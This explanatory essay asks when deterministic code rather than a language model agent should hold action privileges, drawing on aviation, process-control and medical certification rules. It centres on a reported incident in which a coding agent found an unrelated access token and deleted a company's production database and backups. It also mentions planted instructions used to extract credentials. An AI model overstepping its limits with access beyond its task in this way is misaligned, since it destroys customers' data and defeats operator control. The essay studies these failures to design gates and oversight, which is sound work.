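# When a deterministic controller rather than a language model agent should hold an action privilege

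## What it means to hold an action privilege

An action privilege is the technical ability to make an action take effect, such as an access token, permission to write to a disk, or a connection to a valve. A language model agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing a tool call (a request to run some piece of software), reading the result and choosing again. Companies use such agents to edit code, answer customers and manage servers, and much of that work ends in an action that changes something outside the model. For each kind of action, whoever builds an agent has to decide whether the agent should hold the privilege or whether conventional code should hold it and treat the agent's output as a proposal at most. Such code is a deterministic controller if it gives the same output for the same state and input, and if people can read and check its rules.

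### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the production database (the live data customers depend on) of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, gives an early and detailed account. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in staging, the copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's servers. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the job, and sent Railway a single request containing the command volumeDelete. The deletion took nine seconds, by Crane's count,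 and destroyed both the production data and the backups stored on the same volume.

When Crane wrote his post about thirty hours later, nobody could tell him whether the data would come back. PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and he was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway did recover the data, according to the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The company keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

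The two accounts agree on the privilege that made the damage possible. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it was an account token, which, according to Railway's *Public API* documentation, can perform any action its owner can, across everything the owner has. The token could therefore delete a production volume. Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its dashboard, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately.

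Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a weaker token. Crane wrote that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that tokens limited to a single workspace or project existed, but conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Each seems partly right. Railway's documentation page describes tokens that are limited in where they work, but none that are limited in which operations they can perform, apart from a separate login scheme for third-party apps. A token for the staging environment should have prevented this deletion. A token meant for managing domains in production would still have allowed it, as far as the documentation shows.

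On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface would also wait 48 hours, a repair that did not change the agent. A stolen or misused account token can still start a deletion, but the owner now has two days to cancel it.

### How text becomes an action

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer declares a list of tools, each with a name and a set of arguments. The model then produces either an ordinary answer or a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, picks out the request, runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, but there too ordinary code performs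 the operation.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model emits a call to the tool "shell" with a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command and appends the file's text to the prompt, and the model then produces its next output. An agent may make hundreds of such calls before it returns control to the user.

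Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write the loop as a state machine, which makes it easy to see where the privilege sits. At round $r$ the agent has a state $S_r$: the goal, the conversation so far, retrieved material, the available tools and the condition $E_r$ of the environment. The model turns a serialized version of this state into text $Y_r$. Then

$$A_r = \mathrm{Parse}(Y_r), \qquad O_r = \mathcal{E}(A_r; E_r), \qquad S_{r+1} = \mathrm{Update}(S_r, Y_r, A_r, O_r).$$

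The model contributes only the text $Y_r$. The harness parses this text into an action $A_r$, an external system $\mathcal{E}$ executes the action and returns an observation $O_r$, and the observation goes into the next state. Actuation, the step at which a decision changes the world, happens inside $\mathcal{E}$, and the credential matters at that step. In the PocketOS case, $Y_r$ contained a one-line web request with the token in its header. With an invalid token, the same text would have produced an error message.

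Reasoning and privilege are therefore separable. An engineer can change what happens between $A_r$ and $\mathcal{E}$ without changing the model. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar change in Anthropic's hosted agent service. In the first design, code that the model wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker who planted instructions in text the model read could obtain them just by getting the model to look up its own environment. The later design keeps the tokens for outside services in a vault. The agent sends its tool call to a proxy, which fetches the credential and makes the call.

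This is worth doing because it keeps the secret from the agent. PocketOS's token was in a file where an agent could find it, and a vault prevents that. But it doesn't by itself take away the privilege. If the proxy forwards every well-formed request, the agent can still make the action take effect, so it holds the privilege in the sense used here even if it never sees the token. The same is true of Railway's newer connection for agents, which offers short-lived tokens and a predefined set of tools. Abdelwahab concludes that an agent cannot "go rogue" through it, which seems too strong. A fixed set of tools limits the kinds of action an agent can request, but if deletion is among them, the agent can still request the wrong deletion.

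### Four arrangements

There are four ways to divide an action between an agent and conventional code. Clearing out old storage volumes can serve as an example of all four.

| Arrangement | What the agent supplies | What holds the privilege | Clearing out old volumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct action | The action | The agent | The agent sends the delete command with a valid token. |
| Gated proposal | A proposed action | A gate | The agent proposes a deletion. Code checks that the volume belongs to staging and has a recent backup, then sends the command or drops it. |
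| Goal-setting | A goal or parameter | A deterministic controller | The agent picks a retention period between 30 and 90 days. A scheduled script selects and deletes the volumes. |
| Controller alone | Nothing | A deterministic controller | The script runs with a retention period that an engineer chose. |

A gate is code that allows, blocks or replaces each proposed action before it takes effect. The Simplex architecture, from control engineering, goes further and hands control to a simple verified controller when the unverified one gets too close to an unsafe state. Under a gate the agent still composes every action, so the gate's author has to foresee which actions would be harmful. With goal-setting, the agent only picks a value from a permitted range, such as the age limit for deleting volumes, and never composes a delete command. The harm it can do is limited to that of the worst permitted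 value, which may still be harmful. For example, a 30-day limit deletes a 31-day-old volume that somebody needed.

Each action has its own arrangement, so one agent can work under several at once. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox (a set of limits on file and network access) covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex, and that tools from outside servers must enforce their own guardrails. A user who concludes from the sandbox settings that "the agent is sandboxed" may therefore be wrong about every tool except the shell. Crane was similarly surprised when none of the guardrails Cursor advertised against destructive commands stopped the volume deletion. PocketOS was in the direct arrangement for deleting volumes without having chosen it.

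Deterministic code in the path adds safety only to the extent that its conditions track the harm in question. Railway's interface was deterministic, but as Abdelwahab describes it, a caller authenticated and requested a change, and the interface made it. It checked who the caller was but not what the volume was for.

Real systems also combine these arrangements. Railway's own assistant stages destructive operations, and the staging code holds each change until a person has reviewed it. Under the 48-hour rule, a caller with a token starts the deletion and a timer completes it.

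### Four properties behind the word "non-deterministic"

A common reason for withholding privileges from language models is that they are non-deterministic. People use this word for four different properties: random sampling, sensitivity to small changes in input, change after approval, and the lack of a readable specification. These have different remedies, and the best-known one, fixing the random seed, addresses only the first.

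Sampling comes from the way a model picks its next token (a word or piece of a word). It computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)},$$

where the temperature $T$ is a setting that concentrates probability on the top token when it is low. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy support agent with four possible next steps. At $T=1$ it looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with 0.202, asks for clarification with 0.142 and denies the request with 0.019. Two identical requests can thus lead to different actions, and about one run in five ends in an escalation. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, however, and a generator that starts from the same seed produces the same draws. At temperature zero the software simply takes the top token and draws nothing.

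Even a fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same output, because it fixes the random draws but not the probabilities. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues put one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers agreed for 102 tokens. At the next one, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The answers varied because the load on the server varied. The server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. After the researchers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the time for a job from 26 seconds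 to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar method, which also makes random sampling repeatable by using a seed for each request. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that answers diverged even for requests sent strictly one at a time, when the server reused stored work on an earlier stretch of the prompt. With that reuse switched off, the answers repeated token for token. Run-to-run variation therefore has known engineering solutions, and an operator might well accept slower responses for high-stakes actions.

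Even then, a small change in the input can change the agent's action. Suppose the seed gives the toy support agent a draw of 0.65. The sampler lays the probabilities end to end, so a draw below 0.637 selects "look up the order" and 0.65 selects "escalate". If the customer adds a comma and the first probability rises to 0.66, the same seed and draw now select "look up the order". The same can happen at temperature zero when two tokens have nearly equal scores. The Feynman test is indirect evidence that a small disturbance is enough, since rounding error alone switched the answer, and a change of wording will usually affect the scores more than rounding does. Agents in use also rarely receive the same input twice, because their prompts fill up with file contents, clock times and web pages, and as Hydari and Iqbal point out, fixing the seed doesn't stop a web page from changing.

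Conventional code can also be sensitive to small changes in input. A rule that blocks payments above $1,000 will block a payment of $1,000.01 but not one of $1,000. But the threshold is written in the code, so a tester knows to try values on both sides of it.

A system can change after approval even if its model is frozen, meaning that it no longer learns. A frozen model does not drift by itself, so it is not an adaptive component as approval rules for adaptive software use the term, but the system around it can still change. The operator may move to a newer model. Anthropic had built a workaround into its harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early as its context limit approached, then found that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this and the workaround was useless. The change was an improvement, but test results from the older model would have been wrong for the newer one.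 The serving software may also change while the model stays the same, and *Same Request, Different Answer* cites measurements in which that alone moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. Bolin notes that outside tool servers can change the list of tools they offer in the middle of a conversation. Fixing the seed prevents none of these changes. The remedies are to pin versions where the supplier allows it and to test again when something changes.

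The lack of a readable specification is the hardest of the four to remove through engineering. A model's weights determine its behaviour, but nobody can inspect them to find every input that leads to a volumeDelete command. Testing covers only a sample of the possible inputs. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ sequences of just twenty tokens, and agents read far longer prompts.

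Written instructions to the model do not work as a specification, though they look like one. The PocketOS agent had a rule against destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. When Crane questioned it afterwards, the agent quoted the rule and wrote that deleting a volume was far worse than anything the rule named. That "confession" is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, since it is more text from the same model. It does show how much the rule left to interpretation, because a ban on git commands, taken literally, does not cover a request to a hosting company. Crane called such prompts "advisory, not enforcing".

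If PocketOS had run its agent with a fixed seed, repeatable arithmetic and pinned versions of everything, the agent would have been deterministic in the strict mathematical sense. An investigator with a record of every input could have replayed the deletion exactly, but the agent would still have deleted the volume. A rule in Railway's interface against deleting production volumes at an agent's request would have blocked the command, regardless of how the model produced it.

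## How certification regimes treat adaptive and non-deterministic components

Regulators in aviation, process control and medicine have spent decades deciding which software may act without a person checking every step. Their rules mostly depend on whether anyone can state in advance what a component will do and then check it. This condition is harder to meet than a ban on non-determinism, which is how people often summarize the rules. A builder could satisfy such a ban by fixing an agent's seed and arithmetic, but that alone would usually not qualify the agent for a dangerous privilege.

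### How conventional airborne software gets approved

The main standard for software on civil aircraft is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in December 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it as a way to satisfy their regulations, though a manufacturer may propose another. A safety assessment first assigns the software an assurance level, which determines how rigorously it must be developed. Level A applies where a failure could be catastrophic, and level E where it would not affect safety. A developer has to meet 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E.

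Most of these objectives concern how the aircraft's needs are turned into running software. The developer writes high-level requirements for the software, refines them into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and then writes the code. Reviewers check each stage against the one before. The developer also records traces from each requirement down to the code that implements it, and from each piece of code back up to a requirement. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA, explains that the upward traces expose functions that no requirement calls for, so that the developer can remove them.

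Tests also come from the requirements. After running them, the developer measures structural coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests exercised. For example, a gate might delete a storage volume only if the volume belongs to staging and has a recent backup. Level C requires the tests to execute every statement, which takes one test where both conditions are true. Level B also requires the decision to come out both true and false, which takes a second test. Level A also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true. If tests written from the requirements leave some code unexecuted, the tests or requirements are incomplete, or the code contains something nobody specified.

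This evidence applies to one build of the software on one type of computer. The aircraft flies the build that the developer tested, and the developer must revisit the analysis after a later change. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a 2015 survey for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues describe the underlying premise that engineers must completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. They saw serious barriers to certifying adaptive control and artificial intelligence under that premise.

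### What a learning controller cannot show

Wilkinson and colleagues, who worked at Honeywell and NASA, went through the DO-178C objectives for one design, because adaptive systems vary too much for a general verdict. Their example was a flight controller that compares the aircraft's response with a model of how it should respond, then adjusts its own parameters to reduce the difference. These parameters include the gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error. New values take effect only on a trigger, such as a pilot's command or a detected failure. Engineers had used adaptive controllers in guided bombs and research aircraft, but never in a commercial aircraft. The team deliberately chose a fairly easy case, and left out genetic algorithms and self-modifying code because they looked too hard to model.

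A little notation shows where the trouble starts. A conventional controller computes a command $u_t = f(x_t, \theta)$ from the sensor readings $x_t$ and fixed parameters $\theta$. In an adaptive controller the parameters depend on everything that has happened so far:

$$u_t = f(x_t, \theta_t), \qquad \theta_t = g(x_0, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Testing a conventional controller means checking $f$ at the one value of $\theta$ it will use in flight. An adaptive controller has to be safe at every value that learning could produce, and because gains are real numbers, even a narrow range contains infinitely many. The tester also needs to know what output to expect, which depends on the learned state $\theta_t$. Wilkinson and colleagues describe this state as unobservable, and therefore unknown.

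These two difficulties affect a large share of the objectives. Developers struggle to write low-level requirements that fully define the software's behaviour, because that behaviour varies with operating history, and to show through traces that the code contains no unintended function. Limits on running time and memory are also harder to establish, since learning can change how much work the computer does. Other objectives, such as conforming to coding standards and loading the finished program onto the aircraft's computer, seem about as easy to meet as before.

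The team thought more testing would not solve this and proposed restricting what the controller could learn. Engineers would confine each parameter to a range in which they had proved the aircraft stable. A runtime monitor would check the assumptions behind that proof and signal when one was broken or about to be, and the requirements would specify in advance how to recover. To avoid adapting to noise, the controller would also stop learning when the aircraft was flying too steadily to provide useful data. The team thought all of this could fit within the existing regulations.

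That conclusion is more of a plan than a result. The plan needed techniques that did not exist for sorting the learned states into a manageable number of classes and for measuring how many of them the verification had covered. The team also ran out of resources before finishing its analysis of the objectives and recommended a trial on a real system as future work.

The study excluded gain-scheduled controllers, which switch among a few predetermined settings, because the standard methods already handle them. So software may change its behaviour in service and still pass certification if engineers can list the possible settings and check each one. Similarly, an agent that picks a retention period of 30 to 90 whole days for a deletion script has 61 choices, and an engineer can check what the script does under each one.

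### What freezing a model solves

A developer can avoid the problem of changing parameters by training a model on the ground and then freezing it, which makes $\theta$ in the notation above a constant again. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares how the FAA and EASA treat frozen and adaptive models. The FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays as it was at deployment, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting, and plans to limit its first approvals to the former. EASA likewise started with models that developers train offline on labelled examples. It also excluded learned components at assurance levels A and B, so freezing a model did not make it eligible for the most critical functions.

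The best example of a certification route for a frozen model is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins replaced a computationally heavy algorithm with a small neural network. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its intended operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and test results against its requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed in writing on what evidence would show compliance. The function is at level D because it only advises and a pilot decides. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the applicant's account, and an agreed method of compliance at level D shows little about how a network would fare at level A. The agreement does show that the FAA will consider evidence other than a trace from requirements to code.

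Other evidence is necessary because freezing a network does not solve most of the specification problem. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a network's intended behaviour comes from its training data rather than from written requirements, and that nobody can infer a requirement from an individual weight. Structural coverage is also uninformative, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree and a single test can therefore reach 100%. If a developer scrambled all the weights, the network would be useless, but the same test would still execute the same multiplications and additions.

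| What DO-178C relies on | Learning flight controller | Frozen neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements that define complete behaviour | Behaviour varies with operating history | Training data imply the behaviour |
| Traces between requirements and code | Hard to rule out unintended functions | Weights have no readable link to requirements |
| Tests with known expected results | Tester does not know the learned values | Feasible where examples have reference answers |
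| Structural coverage | No measure exists for learned states | One test can reach 100% |
| Same behaviour in service as in testing | Parameters can change in flight | Holds while the model and its platform stay the same |

Developers usually train a neural network on powerful machines and then convert it to run on a small aircraft computer, which can alter its behaviour slightly. EASA expects them to show that this alteration does no harm, and any later change to the platform requires a new impact analysis. Operators of hosted language models often can't control changes to the platform, because the supplier runs the serving software.

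Regulators have looked for a substitute for the missing trace. EASA uses learning assurance, a set of planned activities meant to find and correct errors in the training process and to show that the model will perform well enough on new data. It depends on a declared operational design domain, the range of conditions for which the developer built the model. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen et al., 2026) treats such definitions as central to the method. Engineers then collect data across the domain, test the model on data it has not seen, and try to bound how much worse it could perform in service. The FAA focuses more on measuring the finished model. Its list of characteristics includes the expected error, the model's sensitivity to small changes in input, and whether the data cover every valid input.

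### Why a frozen language model is harder still

An engineer can presumably define the domain of a function that recommends altitudes as ranges of variables such as weight, temperature and wind. A language model agent takes in text, including web pages and error messages that nobody foresaw. A developer can declare that an agent is "for storage maintenance in staging", but this describes the job rather than the inputs. The PocketOS agent was working on a staging task when the unrelated token file entered its input.

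Measuring the error is difficult as well. Testers can compare an altitude recommendation with the output of the algorithm that the network replaced. An agent's task may have hundreds of acceptable sequences of actions and some disastrous ones that look much like them. Testers can score whether the agent completed the task, but an agent can score well on average and still make a rare deletion that outweighs all its successes. The company deploying the agent usually did not train the model, so it cannot document how the developer selected and checked the training data, which is much of what learning assurance requires.

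An agent also has something like the learned state of an adaptive controller. Its weights stay fixed, but its next action depends on the whole conversation so far, and some agents keep notes that they reread days later. The "learned" label fits the model, but the system around it still accumulates history. The agent has the advantage that an engineer can log the full text of the conversation, whereas Wilkinson and colleagues treated the controller's state as hidden. The log helps investigators after an accident but is of little use for approval beforehand.

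### European aviation rules in late 2026

Europe is writing general rules before it approves many applications, while the FAA works from individual projects. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements. The specifications cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet answered them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (Avionics and Testing Innovations) gave 2026 as the planned year, but Ryan still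 described the second proposal as future work in September.

Applicants do not have to wait for these rules, because EASA has been applying its earlier concept papers through special conditions, which are requirements for a single certification project. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first approvals to go to systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun, followed by traffic detection systems.

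The third version of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, goes considerably further. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, dates it to 3 June 2026. It is guidance rather than law, and EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August. The new version adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, in which a program reasons over explicit facts and rules. It also covers Level 3, "advanced automation", on a scale that measures how much authority people hand over. (This scale is separate from the assurance levels A to E, which measure how bad a failure would be.)

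*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the paper's opening chapters, explains the scale. At Level 1 the AI informs or advises, and a person makes every decision. At Level 2 the AI can select and carry out actions, but a person can override it at any moment. At Level 3 the AI has full authority. At Level 3A a person supervises from a distance and steps in when alerted, and at Level 3B nobody is involved. On this scale, an agent that can find a token and delete a volume before its user can react is nearer to Level 3 than to Level 2, even if the user is sitting in front of the screen.

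EASA proposes two kinds of supervision for Level 3, one by a remote person and the other through "delegated oversight", in which an independent system imitates a watchful human. EASA designed both to meet the AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight, though probably not everyone will accept an automated supervisor as human oversight. Although EASA is proposing guidance for Level 3, in October 2024 it did not expect autonomous systems in commercial aviation until after 2050.

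EASA distinguishes ordinary software, in which a person wrote every rule into the code, from symbolic AI such as an expert system, in which a reasoning engine draws its own inferences from a knowledge base. Such a system needs a new kind of assurance, even though engineers can read its facts and rules, and even if it returns the same answer every time.

EASA explicitly puts large language models in scope. According to the essay, the paper allows off-the-shelf models in principle, with strict limits on how critical their function may be and careful evaluation of their performance. It excludes artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that could do any job, because nobody can currently certify one. Industry's plans are also modest. Airbus sees documentation and pilot assistance as initial uses for its work with Mistral AI, a French developer of language models (Aviation Week, *Airbus'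 Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*, 2026). Ryan reports that FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit aid from Kairós Aeroespacial and a finalist in EASA's AI competition, helps crews organize information and compare options, and that its maker told pilots they remain the decision-makers.

However, the paper also proposes giving AI systems credit for preventing accidents, whereas certification has traditionally considered only what happens when a system fails. Under EASA's proposal, an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer could have its required assurance level lowered by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. This matters for privileges generally, since a rule based only on the harm from letting a component act will tend to withhold authority even where the existing arrangement is worse. The net benefit is hard to prove before the system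 has been in service for long, so EASA suggests running it in "shadow operations", gathering data without relying on it.

Aviation still lacks an equivalent of DO-178C for learned components. A joint committee of Europe's EUROCAE and America's SAE is drafting one, ED-324/ARP6983. The draft adds a development path for data and training and connects it to the conventional path for software and hardware. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected publication in mid-2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

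The first edition will cover only assurance levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. The FAA also objects that the draft concentrates too much on the development process and not enough on the finished model. This objection seems right for agents, because a company that buys access to a language model can test the model but has little evidence about how the supplier made it.

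### Process control: IEC 61508 and the CISA guidance

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for electronic systems that keep industrial equipment from hurting people. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a function in continuous use, SIL 3 allows fewer than $10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour, or less than one every thousand years. The 2010 edition rates software techniques at each level. It makes no recommendation on "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

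This entry covers one narrow use of AI, in which software works out how to correct a fault while running. "Not recommended" means that a developer who uses the technique anyway must justify it and agree the justification with the assessor. Engineers sometimes cite the entry as a ban on AI, which overstates both its scope and its force. Dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself around a fault, gets the same marks even though it need not involve AI. That suggests the concern was systems that change themselves in service.

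ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report, deals with modern machine learning more directly. It distinguishes technology that existing safety standards can handle, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. A general-purpose language model controlling a valve would probably fall into the last group. In 2025, ISO and IEC were still drafting a fuller specification, TS 22440.

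In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies gave plant operators more concrete advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary. It sorts uses of AI by the Purdue model, a common way of dividing a plant's systems into layers, from equipment at the bottom to business networks at the top.

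| Layer | Systems | Examples of AI use in the CISA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predictions of maintenance needs and recommendations to operators |
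| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for improving workflows, and joint analysis of plant and business data |

The table gives examples of established and potential uses but doesn't authorize them. It places learned models in layer 1, next to the equipment, while language models typically work in layers 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. CISA and its partners state that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, citing unreliability and fabricated information. Elsewhere they mention that developers usually build randomness into language models, but they don't give this as a reason.

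It is hard to decide what counts as a safety decision. Shutting a valve when the pressure is too high clearly counts. An agent in the business network that postpones a pump's maintenance by six months may also have made a safety decision, even though it never touches a controller. Keeping agents in the upper layers limits the commands they can send, but it is less effective against advice that people follow without checking.

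CISA also says that any process that uses AI should have a failsafe that reverts to traditional automation or manual control, and that operators should set thresholds in advance for when this happens. It recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. The agencies acknowledge that a person may not be fast enough, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. In fast processes, the thresholds therefore matter more than human approval. The conventional automation also has to stay in working order, even if the AI performs well for years.

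### Medical devices and planned change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in accepting learned software that changes after approval. In December 2022, Congress gave it the power to authorize predetermined change control plans, and the agency issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the procedure for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, though a change outside the plan may need one.

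Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans and wants to retrain it each year with scans from new hospitals. The company could submit a plan to the FDA that specifies the test data, the minimum detection rate and the maximum number of false alarms, and requires it to keep the old version if the new one falls short. The FDA would then be approving a procedure for updating the model rather than a single version. An agent's operator could use a similar plan when replacing one language model with another. Such a plan works best if the tests detect the important failures, which is easier for software that looks for strokes than for an agent that might do many different things with a credential.

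### Do these regimes forbid non-determinism?

The claim has some basis in aviation. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, DO-178C's verifiability objectives aim partly for a deterministic and predictable architecture. EUROCAE describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other aircraft software. Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing about the same kind of systems, call the outputs of trained models "neither random nor unpredictable". The two descriptions rely on different senses of determinism, and the claim does not hold up well in the strict mathematical sense.

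The adaptive flight controller shows most clearly that a deterministic component can still be hard to certify. Its analysts noted that it was deterministic given fixed initial conditions, including the learned values. It still had trouble meeting many certification objectives because nobody could specify or test all the states it might reach. EASA's demand for new assurance of symbolic AI supports the same conclusion. IEC 61508 also discourages dynamic reconfiguration at higher integrity levels, even when ordinary deterministic code carries it out.

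The network at Collins was frozen, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe no approval for a component that samples its outputs at random, so we cannot conclude that randomness is harmless. Regulators will probably continue to expect repeatability for critical functions because it makes test results much easier to interpret. Repeatability is close to a precondition for a strong case in these regimes, but a repeatable component can still fail.

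These regimes all tie the strength of the evidence to the harm a failure could do, and all call for a checkable description of acceptable behaviour. They differ in how they handle insufficient evidence. Aviation authorities restrict the component to less critical functions. CISA and its partners keep language models out of safety decisions and require a fallback for AI in general. IEC 61508 allows a justification that satisfies the assessor, and the FDA can approve limits on future changes. Fixing the model, the seed and the arithmetic makes an agent repeatable, which is roughly where the Collins network started. Collins still had to define the operating conditions, document the training data and show adequate performance, even though the function only advises a pilot.

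## How assurance is split between a trusted part and an untrusted one

A component that cannot reach a high assurance level by itself may still take part in a dangerous function if a second, well-verified component guards it. Standards for aircraft, cars and chemical plants all allow this in some form. The arrangement is promising for agents because engineers can specify and check the guard far more thoroughly than the language model.

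The benefit comes from simple arithmetic. Let $F_A$ be the event that an agent proposes a harmful action, and $F_G$ the event that the gate misses it. Harm requires both:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(F_A)\,P(F_G \mid F_A).$$

Suppose the agent and the gate each fail in one job out of 100, and harm occurs when both fail in the same job. If the failures are independent, harm occurs in one job out of 10,000. But if a tenth of the agent's failures have a cause that also disables the gate, harm occurs in at least one job out of 1,000. The gate's average failure rate is the same in both cases, so testing the gate alone would not reveal the difference.

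### Aircraft: a level A guard for a level C function

Civil aviation's rules for allocating assurance levels are in ARP4754, a guideline for developing aircraft systems from the standards body SAE. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), a function's assurance level depends on the severity of a failure and on how the architecture contains it. A component whose failure alone could be catastrophic needs level A. If two independent components would both have to fail to cause a catastrophe, the guideline allows either one at level A and the other no lower than C, or both at level B.

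Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, consider a split between assurance levels A and C for neural networks. A simple monitor at level A checks a complex function at level C and disconnects the function's output when it is invalid. This pattern suits cases where losing the function is less dangerous than a wrong output. If stopping is dangerous, the design also needs a backup that can take over. Using two components at level B would suit a pair of comparable computers better than an agent and its gate, because the agent would need more evidence than at level C.

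Fenn and colleagues give three conditions for lowering the complex function to level C:

- The designer can take credit for the architecture only once. Suppose PocketOS accepted a weakly tested agent because its host delays deletions by 48 hours. It could not then use the same delay to justify a weakly tested gate.
- The monitor must detect every failure condition of the learned function, under all operating conditions.
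- No failure of the learned function may cause the monitor to fail.

They think isolation could satisfy the last condition, but they doubt that learned functions can meet the other requirements, including level C itself. The detection condition seems achievable for an agent when a short rule can describe the harm, such as deleting a production volume. It is much harder to meet for an agent that writes to customers, because no short rule identifies every misleading email.

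Level C is also hard to reach. The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 could eventually help a small network checked by a level A monitor reach it, but it would probably not help a hosted language model do so.

### Cars: decomposition without a floor

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs). According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), ASIL D requires the most rigour and ASIL A the least, the reverse of the letter order used in aviation. A component marked QM, for quality management, needs no safety management.

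The standard's ASIL decomposition lets a designer divide one safety requirement between redundant, sufficiently independent components. A requirement at D can become one at C and one at A, two at B, or one at D and one at QM. The last split is the natural choice for a guarded agent. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) describes the same allocation, in which the learned component counts as unrelated to safety and the monitor takes on the component's full original level. Before claiming this split, engineers must examine how each part can fail and remove any cause that could make both fail.

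The same agent behind the same gate might need level C evidence under the aviation rule and no safety evidence under the automotive one. The automotive rule makes sense if the gate catches every harmful action. For agents, the aviation rule's minimum seems wiser because it provides some protection when the gate fails, and an agent that often proposes harmful actions gives an imperfect gate more chances to miss one.

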